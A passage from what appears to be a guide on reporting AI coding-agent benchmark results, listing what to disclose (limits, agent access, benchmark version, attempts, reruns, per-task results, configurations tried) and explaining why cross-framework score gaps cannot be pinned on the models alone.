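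- **The limits** on steps, time, tokens and context, and what happens to unfinished work. Small limits count too. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, mini-SWE-agent stopped any command after 30 seconds and the other two frameworks had no such limit.
- **What the agent could reach,** such as the internet, later versions of the code or files from earlier runs.
- **The benchmark version.** When the *Benchmarks as Software* researchers repaired faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, scores rose by up to 12 points, although the ranking of 19 agents hardly changed.
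- **The number of attempts per task,** and whether the score is their average or the best of them.
- **A rerun of at least one unchanged configuration,** so that readers can compare the reported gap with ordinary noise.
- **The result of every attempt at every task,** with its cost and token counts. Others can then calculate intervals and look for interactions themselves.
- **How many configurations the team tried.** A developer who tests ten frameworks and publishes the best score can describe that framework perfectly and still give a flattering picture of the model.

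Disclosing that two models ran in different frameworks doesn't make their results comparable. If a report states that one model ran in Codex and the other in Claude Code, readers learn that they can't attribute the gap to the models, but they still don't know how large it would have been in a shared framework. To find out, someone has to run at least one of the models in the other's framework.
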